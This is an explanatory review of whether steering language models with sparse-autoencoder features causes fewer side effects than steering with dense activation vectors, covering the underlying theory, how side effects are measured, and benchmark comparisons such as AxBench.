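# Does steering with sparse-autoencoder features cause fewer side effects than steering with dense vectors?

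## What is being compared, and why expect features to steer more cleanly?

Steering changes a language model's output by editing its activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its next word. The usual method adds a fixed vector that represents a concept, such as refusal or flattery, to the activations at one layer, which shifts the model's text towards that concept. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it needs no retraining, and the user can adjust its strength or turn it off between requests. It also tends to change more than the user wants. A model steered hard towards refusal may turn down harmless requests or get worse at arithmetic. Any unintended change counts as a side effect.

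Dense steering vectors come directly from examples, by averaging or training. Other steering vectors come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to break each activation down into a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, ideally stands for one concept. If features do stand for single concepts, steering with them should cause fewer side effects than steering with dense vectors. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on how both kinds of vector are made.

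### The residual stream and dense vectors

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in the way steering research now uses. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token). Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

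Because everything in the residual stream arrives by addition, an experimenter can add something too. If h is the residual stream at one position and v is a vector of the same length, steering by addition replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The number α is the steering strength. It needs a scale, since activations differ in size between models and layers. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, bring v to length 1 and set α to a chosen multiple of the average length of the activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, the paper behind a benchmark of the same name, tie α to the highest activation of the concept and then try 14 different multiples of it.

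The simplest dense vector is the mean-difference vector. Collect the activations h⁺ from a set P of texts that show the concept, collect the activations h⁻ from a set N of texts that do not, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (1/|P|) Σ h⁺ − (1/|N|) Σ h⁻

Subtracting one set's average activations from the other's cancels what the two sets have in common and leaves whatever differs between them on average. For example, to obtain an "unsafe" direction, Hiramatsu and colleagues took answers with the highest severity grade in a safety dataset, averaged the activations over all their tokens, and subtracted the average for answers graded safe. Wu and colleagues trace the technique to 2016 work on image generators, before it was used on language models.

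A dense vector can also come from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks in general. The model's own weights stay frozen and only the vector w changes. In the version that Wu and colleagues call a supervised steering vector, the experimenter adds w at every position, feeds in responses that show the concept, and adjusts w to minimise

−Σ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, with h replaced by h + w)

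that is, to make each token yₜ of those responses as probable as possible. Wu and colleagues also propose a variant, ReFT-r1, which trains one vector to do two jobs. The dot product of the vector with an activation serves as a detector of the concept, and the average of the strongest detections in a text sets how much of the vector to add. With 144 examples per concept, the training data for such a vector costs less than a cent.

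A mean-difference vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of text, and calculating it doesn't involve the model's output. For a learned vector, gradient descent optimizes the vector for its effect on that output.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

There is no reason to expect a single dimension of the residual stream to hold a concept, so we can't expect to steer toward a concept by turning one dimension up. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Neurons, the individual units inside the layers, look more promising, but a single neuron often responds to inputs with unrelated meanings. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

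The standard explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. But if the directions can overlap slightly, so that they are only nearly at right angles, a space of several thousand dimensions has room for vastly more. A figure from Elhage and colleagues shows the pressure to pack concepts in this way. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

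If an activation is the sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, then an algorithm that knows to look for few directions may be able to recover them. An SAE is such an algorithm. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature activations z, most of which are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = b′ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

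Here σ sets small or negative values to zero, F is the width of the dictionary, and dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation x̂. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the feature activations, which favours rebuilding x accurately with few features active at once. Some designs penalise total activation, some penalise the number of active features, and others keep only the k largest activations.

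In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used a much smaller SAE on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, with 24,576 features, 32 of them active at a time. The number of features in an SAE affects what each one represents. As the number grows, a concept may split among several narrower features, or a feature may lose some of its cases to a more specific one.

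Every feature has an encoder vector and a decoder direction, and one could try to steer with either. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, explain why the decoder direction is the natural choice. The encoder is a detector, so its weights have to pick out the signal and cancel whatever gets confused with it, and they need not resemble the signal. The decoder generates the activation, and its directions show what the SAE has learned the signal looks like.

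Training an SAE doesn't label its features, so researchers usually show a language model the passages on which a feature is most active and ask it for a description. The labels that Wu and colleagues used came mostly from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and they tended to describe particular words rather than abstract ideas. A language model can also check a label. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each of four hand-picked features from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the labels well, and weak ones matched them less well. These labels and grades are based on the text that activates a feature, not on the effects of editing it.

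### Three ways to steer with a feature

The most direct method adds αd to the residual stream, where d is the decoder direction of the chosen feature, as with any other steering vector. The SAE supplies d but is not used during the run.

Another method fixes the feature's activation at a value c, an operation usually known as clamping. The experimenter runs the encoder on x, overwrites the feature's activation z with c, leaves the other features as they are, and decodes. The decoded vector is only a reconstruction, however, and it lacks whatever the SAE failed to capture in the first place. So there is one more step: compute the reconstruction error e = x − x̂ from the unedited activation and add it back. Writing x̂′ for the edited reconstruction, the result is

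x̂′ + e = x̂ + (c − z)d + x − x̂ = x + (c − z)d

The only part of the SAE that remains is a multiple of one decoder direction, d. Clamping with the error restored therefore amounts to adding d at a strength that varies from token to token. If the feature is clamped to c = 10, the change is +10d on a token where its activation was 0, +7d where it was 3, and −2d where it was 12.

One can also replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction before passing it to the next layer. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as the basic form of SAE steering and treat adding back the error term as an optional correction, which they apply in their own experiments. A comparison of side effects needs this correction. Without it, the next layer receives x + (c − z)d − e, and the −e term remains even when c equals z and there is no steering. If a reconstruction captures 65% of the variance, the error has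 a typical length of √0.35, or about 0.59, relative to the typical distance of an activation from the mean. Any loss of fluency would then combine the effects of steering and reconstruction error, making a dense vector, which never passes through an SAE, look better than it should. Restoring the error removes this problem and makes replacement identical to clamping.

The choice between addition and clamping still affects results. Wu and colleagues give steered text a single score from 0 to 2 for how well it shows the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. Averaged over two layers in each of two Google Gemma 2 models, features scored 0.165 with addition and 0.088 with clamping. The gap was wide on the 2-billion-parameter model and much narrower on the 9-billion-parameter one. A version of clamping that only ever raised activations scored 0.090, so clamping's lower score does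 not seem to come from pulling down activations that are already high. A poor score for features can therefore partly reflect how they were applied. All three methods are forms of raw feature steering, which uses the SAE's decoder direction unchanged.

### Where the expectation came from

In 2023 a team at Anthropic extracted interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on larger models. Templeton and colleagues showed in May 2024 that it did, and their demonstrations are a large part of why people associate SAE features with precise control.

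The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Clamping it at ten times its highest observed activation made Claude describe itself as the bridge. A feature for errors in code is better evidence of precision. It was active on a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. Clamping it high on a correct program made the model report a nonexistent error. Clamping it to a negative value on a faulty program made the model print the output the program would have produced without the fault. In both cases, a label based only on where the feature was active predicted its effect where it was not active.

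Templeton and colleagues also ran a small comparison with dense vectors. They took seven features that had steered successfully and built a mean-difference vector for each concept from the same few examples they had used to find the feature. The two methods worked about equally well for two of the concepts. For the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature steered the model usefully.

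This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The seven cases were included because the feature had already worked, and the dense vectors were built from only one or two examples, while later studies use a hundred or more. The researchers judged by eye whether the outputs showed the intended effect, and did not measure side effects. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that dense vectors might do as well or better with more data, and saw features as mainly valuable for revealing concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The expectation that features would steer more cleanly persisted despite these caveats, but by October 2025 the literature had become more mixed. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) noted that, in earlier work, individual features varied widely in how useful they were for steering.

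### The purity argument

Behind the demonstrations lies an argument for why features should cause fewer side effects. It has four premises:

1. A dense vector mixes the target concept with unrelated content.
2. A feature's decoder direction carries the target concept and nothing else.
3. The unrelated content in a steering vector is what causes the side effects.
4. A feature that detects one concept also produces one effect when someone edits it.

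If all four premises hold, a feature that moves the target as far as a dense vector does will cause fewer side effects. Each premise can fail while the others hold, and each can be tested. Researchers can decompose a dense vector to see what it contains, or search a large body of text for places where a feature is active on the wrong concept or inactive on the right one. They can also remove the unrelated part of a vector and check whether the side effects disappear too, or edit a feature in many contexts and record everything that changes.

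The first premise has the most support. Hiramatsu and colleagues start from the idea that mean-difference vectors "entangle multiple semantic and stylistic concepts", which makes their effects hard to predict. This happens because the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of text, wanted or not. The training data in *AXBENCH* illustrate this. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that show the concept, while the model to be steered wrote the texts without it, in answer to a broader mix of instructions. The average difference between the two sets presumably includes the difference between the two models' prose styles.

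*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) formalizes the problem. Suppose a method can recover the directions a₁, a₂, … of several concepts only up to an unknown linear mixture. The vector it returns for concept k is then a weighted sum L₁ₖa₁ + L₂ₖa₂ + …, and adding that vector can shift all of those concepts. Undoing the mixture requires, for each concept, pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. Such pairs are hard to find for concepts as diffuse as honesty or tone.

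Hiramatsu and colleagues give two examples of how mixing can cause harm. A vector for happiness made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and steering along a direction for awareness of gender bias made age bias worse. The second example doesn't fit the purity argument well, because that direction was an SAE feature. Either the feature represented more than its label described, or it was pure and still had more than one effect.

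The second premise rests on the training objective. Training a network to reconstruct activations from few parts encourages each part to become a recurring unit of meaning, and the specificity grades for four Claude 3 Sonnet features suggest that some parts do. But those features were selected for being easy to interpret, and the objective rewards only accurate reconstruction and the use of few parts, so features that each have a single meaning are a hoped-for by-product.

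As for the third premise, steering can also do damage simply by being too strong. Templeton and colleagues found that clamping a feature at around 100 times its maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. In *AxBench*, stronger steering made responses follow their instructions less well under every method tested, dense or sparse. Even a perfectly pure vector, if strong enough, would push activations outside the range that occurred in training. Purity can at best remove the damage caused by pushing in the wrong direction.

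The fourth premise is easy to miss because it connects two properties that are both called "monosemantic". A feature is activation-monosemantic if it is active on only one concept, and causally monosemantic if editing it changes only one thing, and the same thing in every context. A feature may have one property without the other. O'Brien and colleagues note that descriptions of when a feature is active can fail to predict what steering with it does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes the same distinction in its subtitle, between a label that names an activation regime and one that names a causal axis.

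### A worked example

Let t be the direction of the target concept and u an unrelated direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Suppose that a dense vector works out as

v = 0.8t + 0.6u

which also has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. To push the activation 8 units along t, the experimenter must set α to 10, and this adds 6 units along u as well. A pure feature, whose decoder direction is t itself, reaches the same 8 units with α at 8 and adds nothing along u. It gets there with a shorter push, too, 8 units in total against 10, so it should do slightly less damage by force alone.

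"Nothing along u" is an idealisation. In superposition, feature directions overlap slightly. If t has a cosine of 0.1 with another feature's direction, a push of 8 along t also moves the activation by 0.8 along that direction. Each overlap is small, but a dictionary has a great many of them.

The example so far covers the activation at one layer, but side effects occur in the output, after later layers have processed that activation. Suppose the output changes in proportion to the steering, so that each unit along t produces one unit of the wanted behaviour and a units of some unwanted behaviour, while each unit along u produces b units of the unwanted behaviour. The dense vector then causes 8a + 6b units of side effect, while the pure feature causes 8a.

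| Unwanted behaviour per unit of t (a) | Unwanted behaviour per unit of u (b) | Side effect of the dense vector | Side effect of the pure feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | −1 | 0 | 6 |

The purity argument applies to the first row. In the second row, later layers turn t itself into two effects, which halves the feature's relative advantage. In the third row, the feature has no advantage. The dense vector contains as much u as before, but no later layer turns u into an effect, so the entire side effect comes from the target direction that both vectors share. The feature would still appear cleaner in a test that measured only the activations.

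In the last row, the impure vector steers more cleanly because its extra component happens to cancel the unwanted effect of t. Averaging would find such a component only by luck. Gradient descent is more likely to find one because it adjusts the vector based on the model's responses, and it will favour a component along u if that makes the desired responses more probable. Training an SAE only to reconstruct activations doesn't use that information. Real layers are also nonlinear, so a and b would change with the prompt and the steering strength.

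## How are side effects measured, and when is a comparison fair?

The worked example treated side effects as a single number. In an experiment, researchers have to choose which unintended changes to measure, how to combine the measurements, and how strongly to steer with each vector. Each choice can change which method appears to cause fewer side effects.

### What each measure picks up

Most steering studies have a second language model, the judge, rate the steered text. The AxBench score, for example, combines three ratings from GPT-4o-mini, each 0, 1 or 2, for concept, instruction and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same judge and reprints its instructions. The judge is told to ignore relevance when rating fluency, and to rate instruction only by whether the text is on topic, even if it is incoherent or uninformative. Judge ratings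 therefore pick up garbled and off-topic text but miss lost knowledge. A fluent answer to a chemistry question can get full marks for fluency and instruction even if the chemistry is wrong.

Judges also make mistakes. When five people each rated 30 steered texts from AxBench, their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's. The judge was about as reliable as a person, but at that level of agreement only averages over many responses are informative. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a different judge on about 1,200 texts. Its agreement with people, measured by a kappa coefficient (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for instruction following. The judge gave 72% of the texts the top rating for instruction following, which leaves little room to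 detect mild damage.

Perplexity is a cheaper stand-in for fluency. A reference model reads the text y₁ … y_T, and the score is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

so predictable text scores low, which is supposed to be good. Across 48 combinations of model and method, Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0 between perplexity and judged fluency. Steered text often fails by repeating itself, and repetition is very predictable. One model steered towards carrots wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Meanwhile some fine-tuned models wrote fluent but unusual prose, which raised their perplexity. A much simpler measure, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, correlated with fluency at 0.81. It works because it detects repetition, so it may not register subtler damage.

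Accuracy on unrelated benchmarks can reveal losses of knowledge and reasoning that a fluency rating misses, but what it detects depends on the format of the test. Yang and colleagues score MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers. The model writes nothing, so it could score well even if it would start repeating itself after ten words. Their mathematics test does require writing, up to 1,024 tokens per problem. Macocco and colleagues argue that MMLU is a poor check on steering because recognising facts has little to do with the styles and personas people usually steer for. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that MMLU was the most sensitive of three capability benchmarks on Llama-3.3-70B. It fell by 16 points under one method, which was correcting harmless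 inputs unnecessarily. Although a fall in MMLU is good evidence of a side effect, a stable score is weak evidence that there are none.

Accuracy may also fall because of the requested behaviour rather than the edit to the activations. For example, a model that answers in one sentence has less room to reason, whether it was steered or prompted to be brief. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) checks for this by also testing a prompt that asks for the behaviour. Prompting did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that the accuracy lost under feature steering came from the edit. However, prompting also produced less of the behaviour than steering did, so the comparison is not exact.

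Another approach is to compare the steered output with the same model's unsteered output. Macocco and colleagues count the parts of speech in both sets of text and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This needs no judge and can reveal changes of style that nobody thought to look for. But the divergence also includes the intended change, and a different mix of nouns and verbs isn't necessarily a worse one. A judge can assess whether the output got better or worse by choosing between the steered and unsteered answers to each instruction. If the steered answers win less than 50% of the time, steering has made them worse.

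The most direct test of targeting is to record what else moved. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, generate text with and without steering, feed both sets back through the model, and use an SAE to compute

y = (average feature activations on steered text) − (average on unsteered text)

The vector y has one entry for each of the SAE's 16,384 features, more than anyone could list by hand. Some of these features are hard to interpret. In one example, the largest entry was three times the next largest and belonged to a feature that was active on 45% of tokens with no clear pattern. If the SAE never learned a concept, y has no separate entry for changes in that concept.

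In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) instead use 67 named behaviours, such as explanation depth and refusal. They steer towards one behaviour at five strengths, have a judge rate all 67 on a scale from 1 to 4, and fit a line to each behaviour's rating as the strength rises. The prompts come from six sets, including coding problems and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour can only change on prompts where it could appear. With mean-difference vectors on three models, between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions moved the ratings by about 0.007 points.

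Counting affected behaviours can exaggerate how widely side effects spread, though. A single pattern, how long and elaborate the answers were, explained about 64% of the variation in these effects, so a vector that "affects 20 behaviours" may mostly be changing one thing. Ong and colleagues also kept the steering strength below the point where text degenerates, so their figures exclude the damage that fluency ratings detect best.

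### Combined scores

Researchers usually want to summarize this many measures in a single number. Yang and colleagues average eleven side effects, each expressed as a fraction of its possible range. A fall in fluency from 2 to 1.5, for example, counts as 0.25, and an overall score of 0.10 means the model lost a tenth of the range on average. In such an average, gains on some measures offset losses on others, and some of the gains can be spurious. A model that produces only gibberish gives no harmful instructions and refuses no harmless requests, so two of the eleven measures could improve as its output becomes incoherent. The ranking of steering methods also depends on which measure is used, particularly for the smaller of the two models tested.

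The overall score in AxBench includes the intended effect as well. It is the harmonic mean of the concept rating C, the instruction rating I and the fluency rating F:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

with a score of 0 if any rating is 0. A response with a faint trace of the concept and no damage has ratings of (1, 2, 2) and scores 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If steering does nothing at all, the ratings are (0, 2, 2) and the score is 0. If steering fills the response with the concept and wrecks everything else, the ratings are (2, 0, 0) and the score is again 0.

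A low combined score therefore does not by itself show that steering damaged the text. For example, features in AxBench average 0.165, which would result if 11% of responses scored 1.5 and the other 89% scored 0. Those 89% could be good text that lacks the concept or badly damaged text, and we can tell which only from the separate ratings.

Chalnev and colleagues multiply a behaviour score by a coherence score, both between 0 and 1, but the product doesn't measure side effects separately. Their unsteered model scored 0.64 for coherence and 0 for behaviour, so its product was 0 even though steering had caused no side effects. A vector that scored 0.3 for behaviour and 0.9 for coherence would get the same product, 0.27, as one that scored 0.9 for behaviour and 0.3 for coherence, although the second leaves the text much less coherent.

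The order of averaging and combining scores also matters. Chalnev and colleagues average each score over many texts, then multiply the averages. Suppose half the texts are on-topic nonsense and the other half are coherent but off-topic. Both averages are 0.5 and their product is 0.25, even though no text is both on-topic and coherent. Taking the harmonic mean of each text's two scores and then averaging would give 0.

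### Matching the strength

Side effects generally grow with steering strength, so comparing a weakly applied vector with a strongly applied one mostly measures the difference in strength. AxBench and Chalnev and colleagues compare methods at the strength that gives each its highest combined score. This suits a user who wants the best available compromise, but the methods may produce quite different levels of the intended effect at those strengths.

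One alternative is to give both vectors the same length. The raw multiplier won't do for this, as Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, point out, because its meaning changes from method to method. They measure the size of the edit relative to the activation, ‖x′ − x‖/‖x‖, where x′ is the edited activation. In their setup SAE steering could never have an edit size near zero, since they passed on the SAE's imperfect reconstruction without restoring the error. Even without that complication, models are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Suppose two vectors gave these results:

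| Vector | Length | Concept rating | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Feature | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Feature | 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

At equal vector length, the sparse-autoencoder feature appears to cause fewer side effects than the dense vector, but only because it produces half the intended effect. When both produce the same intended effect, the feature reduces fluency more than the dense vector does.

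Another option is to scale each vector until the model's loss, the average of −log P per token, has risen by a fixed amount. Chalnev and colleagues use a rise of 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.65, to compare a large collection of vectors. This allows for the model being more sensitive to some vectors than to others. But a model steered towards weddings will predict ordinary text less well partly because it now gives wedding-related words more probability, so the rise in loss includes the intended effect as well as the side effects. Setting the same rise for every vector therefore fixes part of what a study of side effects is supposed to compare.

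The purity argument is about vectors that move the target equally far, so a fair test matches vectors on target effect and then compares their other effects. Matching on length or loss is also reasonable, but it doesn't test targeting. Matching on length shows which vector moves the target more per unit of length, and matching on loss shows which moves it more for the same disturbance to the model.

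The best way to compare methods is to plot side effects against target effect over the whole range of steering strengths, as Yang and colleagues do with their eleven-part average and Bhalla and colleagues do with coherence. If one method has fewer side effects at every level of target effect that both can reach, it is more targeted on that measure. If the curves cross, the answer depends on how strongly the user needs to steer. A method that never has much target effect can't be compared this way, and Yang and colleagues leave out of their main plots any method whose concept rating peaks below 0.2. The concept rating is also an imperfect basis for matching methods, because a model can get a high rating by repeating the concept's name.

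### What else can tilt a comparison

The choice of concepts can bias the comparison. AxBench takes its concepts from the labels of SAE features, which favours features because every concept then has a feature with a matching label. A user with their own concept couldn't count on that. But the labels are sometimes wrong, and a wrong label disadvantages only the feature. Bhalla and colleagues found that a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes represented beans and coffee beans. A dense vector for the same label would come from texts written to fit it, so it would target coffee. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this problem by matching features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, then keeping the 50 best-matching pairs. Keeping only the best matches favours features again, because it selects concepts that the SAE happens to have learned well.

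Dense vectors are also computed from labelled examples, while choosing a feature by its label uses none. To make the comparison fairer, Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the feature whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. These features steered slightly worse than those chosen by label, so equal access to data does not help if features are selected for how well they detect the concept. The quality of the examples matters as well as their number. Yang and colleagues had one model write the texts with and without the concept in response to the same instruction. This avoids the mixture of authors in the AxBench data and should give a cleaner mean-difference vector.

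Concepts also differ in the steering strength they need. Using one strength for all of them will steer some too strongly and barely affect others, which most disadvantages the method whose required strength varies most. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength across all features, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose it separately for every method and concept. They chose the best strength using only five instructions and tested it on another five. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 responses per strength and repeated the split many times, which makes a lucky or unlucky choice less likely.

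The SAE may also have been trained on a different version of the model from the one being steered. For Gemma-2-2B, Wu and colleagues had to steer the instruction-tuned model with SAEs trained on the base model, the version before instruction tuning. The dense vectors came from the instruction-tuned model. This mismatch may have lowered the SAE features' scores, but their average score was almost the same on Gemma-2-9B, where the SAE labels came from an instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning also affects dense steering. Macocco and colleagues found that three dense methods that worked on base models barely raised the concept rating on instruction-tuned ones. Chalnev and colleagues steered a base model, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from AxBench.

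Judge errors add only noise if they affect every method equally. Jørgensen and Hansen found texts that were close to the target concept, or matched it, but still got a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, students rated some aspects of the texts more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, though there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured any method. Even an impartial judge can affect methods unequally if it is strict, because the overall score is a harmonic mean. For an otherwise perfect response, lowering the concept rating from 2 to 1 takes the overall score from 2 to 1.5, while lowering it from 1 to 0 takes the score from 1.5 to 0. The same one-point error lowers the score three times as much when the concept is faint, so it most affects methods with weak effects.

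## How do features score against dense vectors and prompts on shared benchmarks?

Most later comparisons build on AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in January 2025. SAE features scored below mean-difference vectors on it and far below the best learned vectors, and none of these methods came close to a plain prompt asking the model to include the concept. Later tests have mostly found the same order for raw feature steering, though they also show that some of the gap comes from how the benchmark is built.

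### AxBench

The benchmark covers Gemma-2-2B at layers 10 and 20 and Gemma-2-9B at layers 20 and 31. For each of the four settings, Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations", from the published labels of an SAE trained at that layer. They gave the methods that need examples 144 texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. They then tested each steering method on general instructions, using the best of 14 strengths for each concept, and reported the harmonic-mean score, which has a maximum of 2.

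Prompting did not require a steering strength. Instead, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short text to go before the instruction, telling the model to include the concept even where it seemed out of place.

Prompting averaged 0.894 and fine-tuning came next. Among the methods that edit activations, ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543, mean-difference vectors 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. The scores by layer show where the differences lie:

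| Model and layer | ReFT-r1 | Mean-difference vector | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |

The mean-difference vector outscores the feature by 0.12 and 0.13 points at the two models' earlier layers, but by only about 0.02 at the later layers. ReFT-r1 scores roughly three times as high as the feature at all of these layers.

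Wu and colleagues also compare methods concept by concept. In their win-rate table, ReFT-r1 beats the feature on 81.8% of concepts and the mean-difference vector beats it on 58.7%. (The paper's text gives 88.0% and 61.6%.) The mean-difference vector's lead is modest, since the feature does at least as well on about two in five concepts.

Wu and colleagues tested four more dense vectors, and all four scored below SAE features, so the result doesn't show that dense vectors in general steer better than sparse ones. Two of the four rely on principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and that variation may have nothing to do with the concept. Another was the weight vector of a linear probe, a classifier trained to tell texts with the concept from texts without it. The probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts, but it steered badly. This is probably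 because a detector's weights need not point along the signal, which also makes an SAE's encoder a poor choice for steering.

The supervised steering vector, which is trained by gradient descent only to make responses containing the concept more likely, scored lowest. So a dense vector, even one trained on the model's output, can score lower than a feature picked by its label.

### Damage or weak effect?

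Features seem to score 0.165 mainly because they add too little of the concept to the text, rather than because they damage it. The score alone can't distinguish these causes, but the appendix of the AxBench paper plots the concept rating against the instruction rating as the steering strength changes. As the strength increases, the average instruction rating for features falls from near 2 to about 0.5, but their average concept rating never gets much above 0.4 out of 2. The highest average concept ratings across all the steering methods are around 1.2.

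This doesn't show that features have no side effects. When the concept is faint at low strength, turning up the average feature in AxBench adds little of the concept and makes the output much less relevant to the instruction. That is a lot of damage per unit of intended effect, which is the measure that matters for the purity argument. But these are averages over 500 concepts, and an average of 0.4 could mean that every feature has a slight effect, or that one in five works perfectly and the rest do nothing.

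Wu and colleagues found that small clamping values changed the model's behaviour about as much as large ones, raising the concept rating and lowering the instruction rating in both cases. They describe this trend as odd and don't explain it.

A larger comparison from October 2026 separates effect from damage more cleanly. Yang and colleagues ran 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, with concepts again taken from SAE labels but with new training texts. On the smaller model they tabulate what each method gained and lost relative to the unsteered model, leaving out any method that raised the overall score by less than 0.1. Both ways of choosing SAE features fell below that line, as did probes and principal components. For the methods that passed, the changes look like this, each on a scale of 0 to 2:

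| Method | Concept gained | Instruction lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.706 | 0.541 | 0.348 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |

ReFT-r1 and the mean-difference vector each lose 0.525 points on instruction and fluency combined, but ReFT-r1 raises the concept score more than twice as much. The two dense vectors therefore differ greatly in targeting, even though they are built from the same examples. Prompting raises the concept score more than either vector and loses about a quarter as much on instruction and fluency.

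These losses were measured with English instructions. When Yang and colleagues gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the mean-difference vector introduced the concept about as strongly as before (0.309), but its losses more than doubled, to 0.606 for instruction and 0.578 for fluency. ReFT-r1's losses also rose, to 0.562 and 0.395. A benchmark that tests vectors on the kind of prompt they were derived from will therefore understate their side effects. The table omits features because they had too little effect.

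No method that edits activations produced more of the concept than prompting without also causing more harm, averaged over eleven side effects. To check whether this depended on weighting the eleven equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. The result held in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. When they put nearly all the weight on a few measures, it held in 89% and 92%, so a user who cares about only one or two kinds of side effect might find a better method than prompting.

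Among the steering methods, the results divide by whether a direction was trained on the model's output, rather than by whether it was dense or sparse. Mean-difference vectors, which are dense, and SAE features are both obtained without feedback from the output, and both generally had worse trade-offs than vectors trained on it. The trained method with the highest concept rating, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), varies the steering strength from token to token. Applied at every layer of the smaller model, it raised the concept rating by 1.312 points, well above prompting, and lowered fluency by only 0.068 points. It also lowered the instruction rating by 0.484 points, more than four times as much as prompting did.

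### How ReFT-r1 learns its vector

ReFT-r1 uses a single vector w both to detect a concept and to produce it. For each token i, the detector computes

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

so a token counts as showing the concept to the extent that its activation points along w. The k highest values in the text are then averaged to give ā, and training edits every activation to

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + āw

Gradient descent adjusts w to minimise

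−Σ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, with h replaced by h′) + λ Σ aᵢ

where the second sum runs over the tokens outside the top k. Yang and colleagues used k = 8 and λ = 0.005. The first term is the loss that trains the supervised steering vector, applied to h′. The second pushes the detector towards zero on most tokens, so that only a few of them signal the concept. In this respect w resembles an SAE feature, which should also be active on few tokens, but labelled examples decide what it stands for and the model's output decides where it points. At test time the experimenter sets the strength directly, as with the other vectors.

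The vector trained by gradient descent has an advantage over the mean-difference vector because averaging keeps every difference between the two sets of text, while gradient descent favors the differences that help produce the responses.

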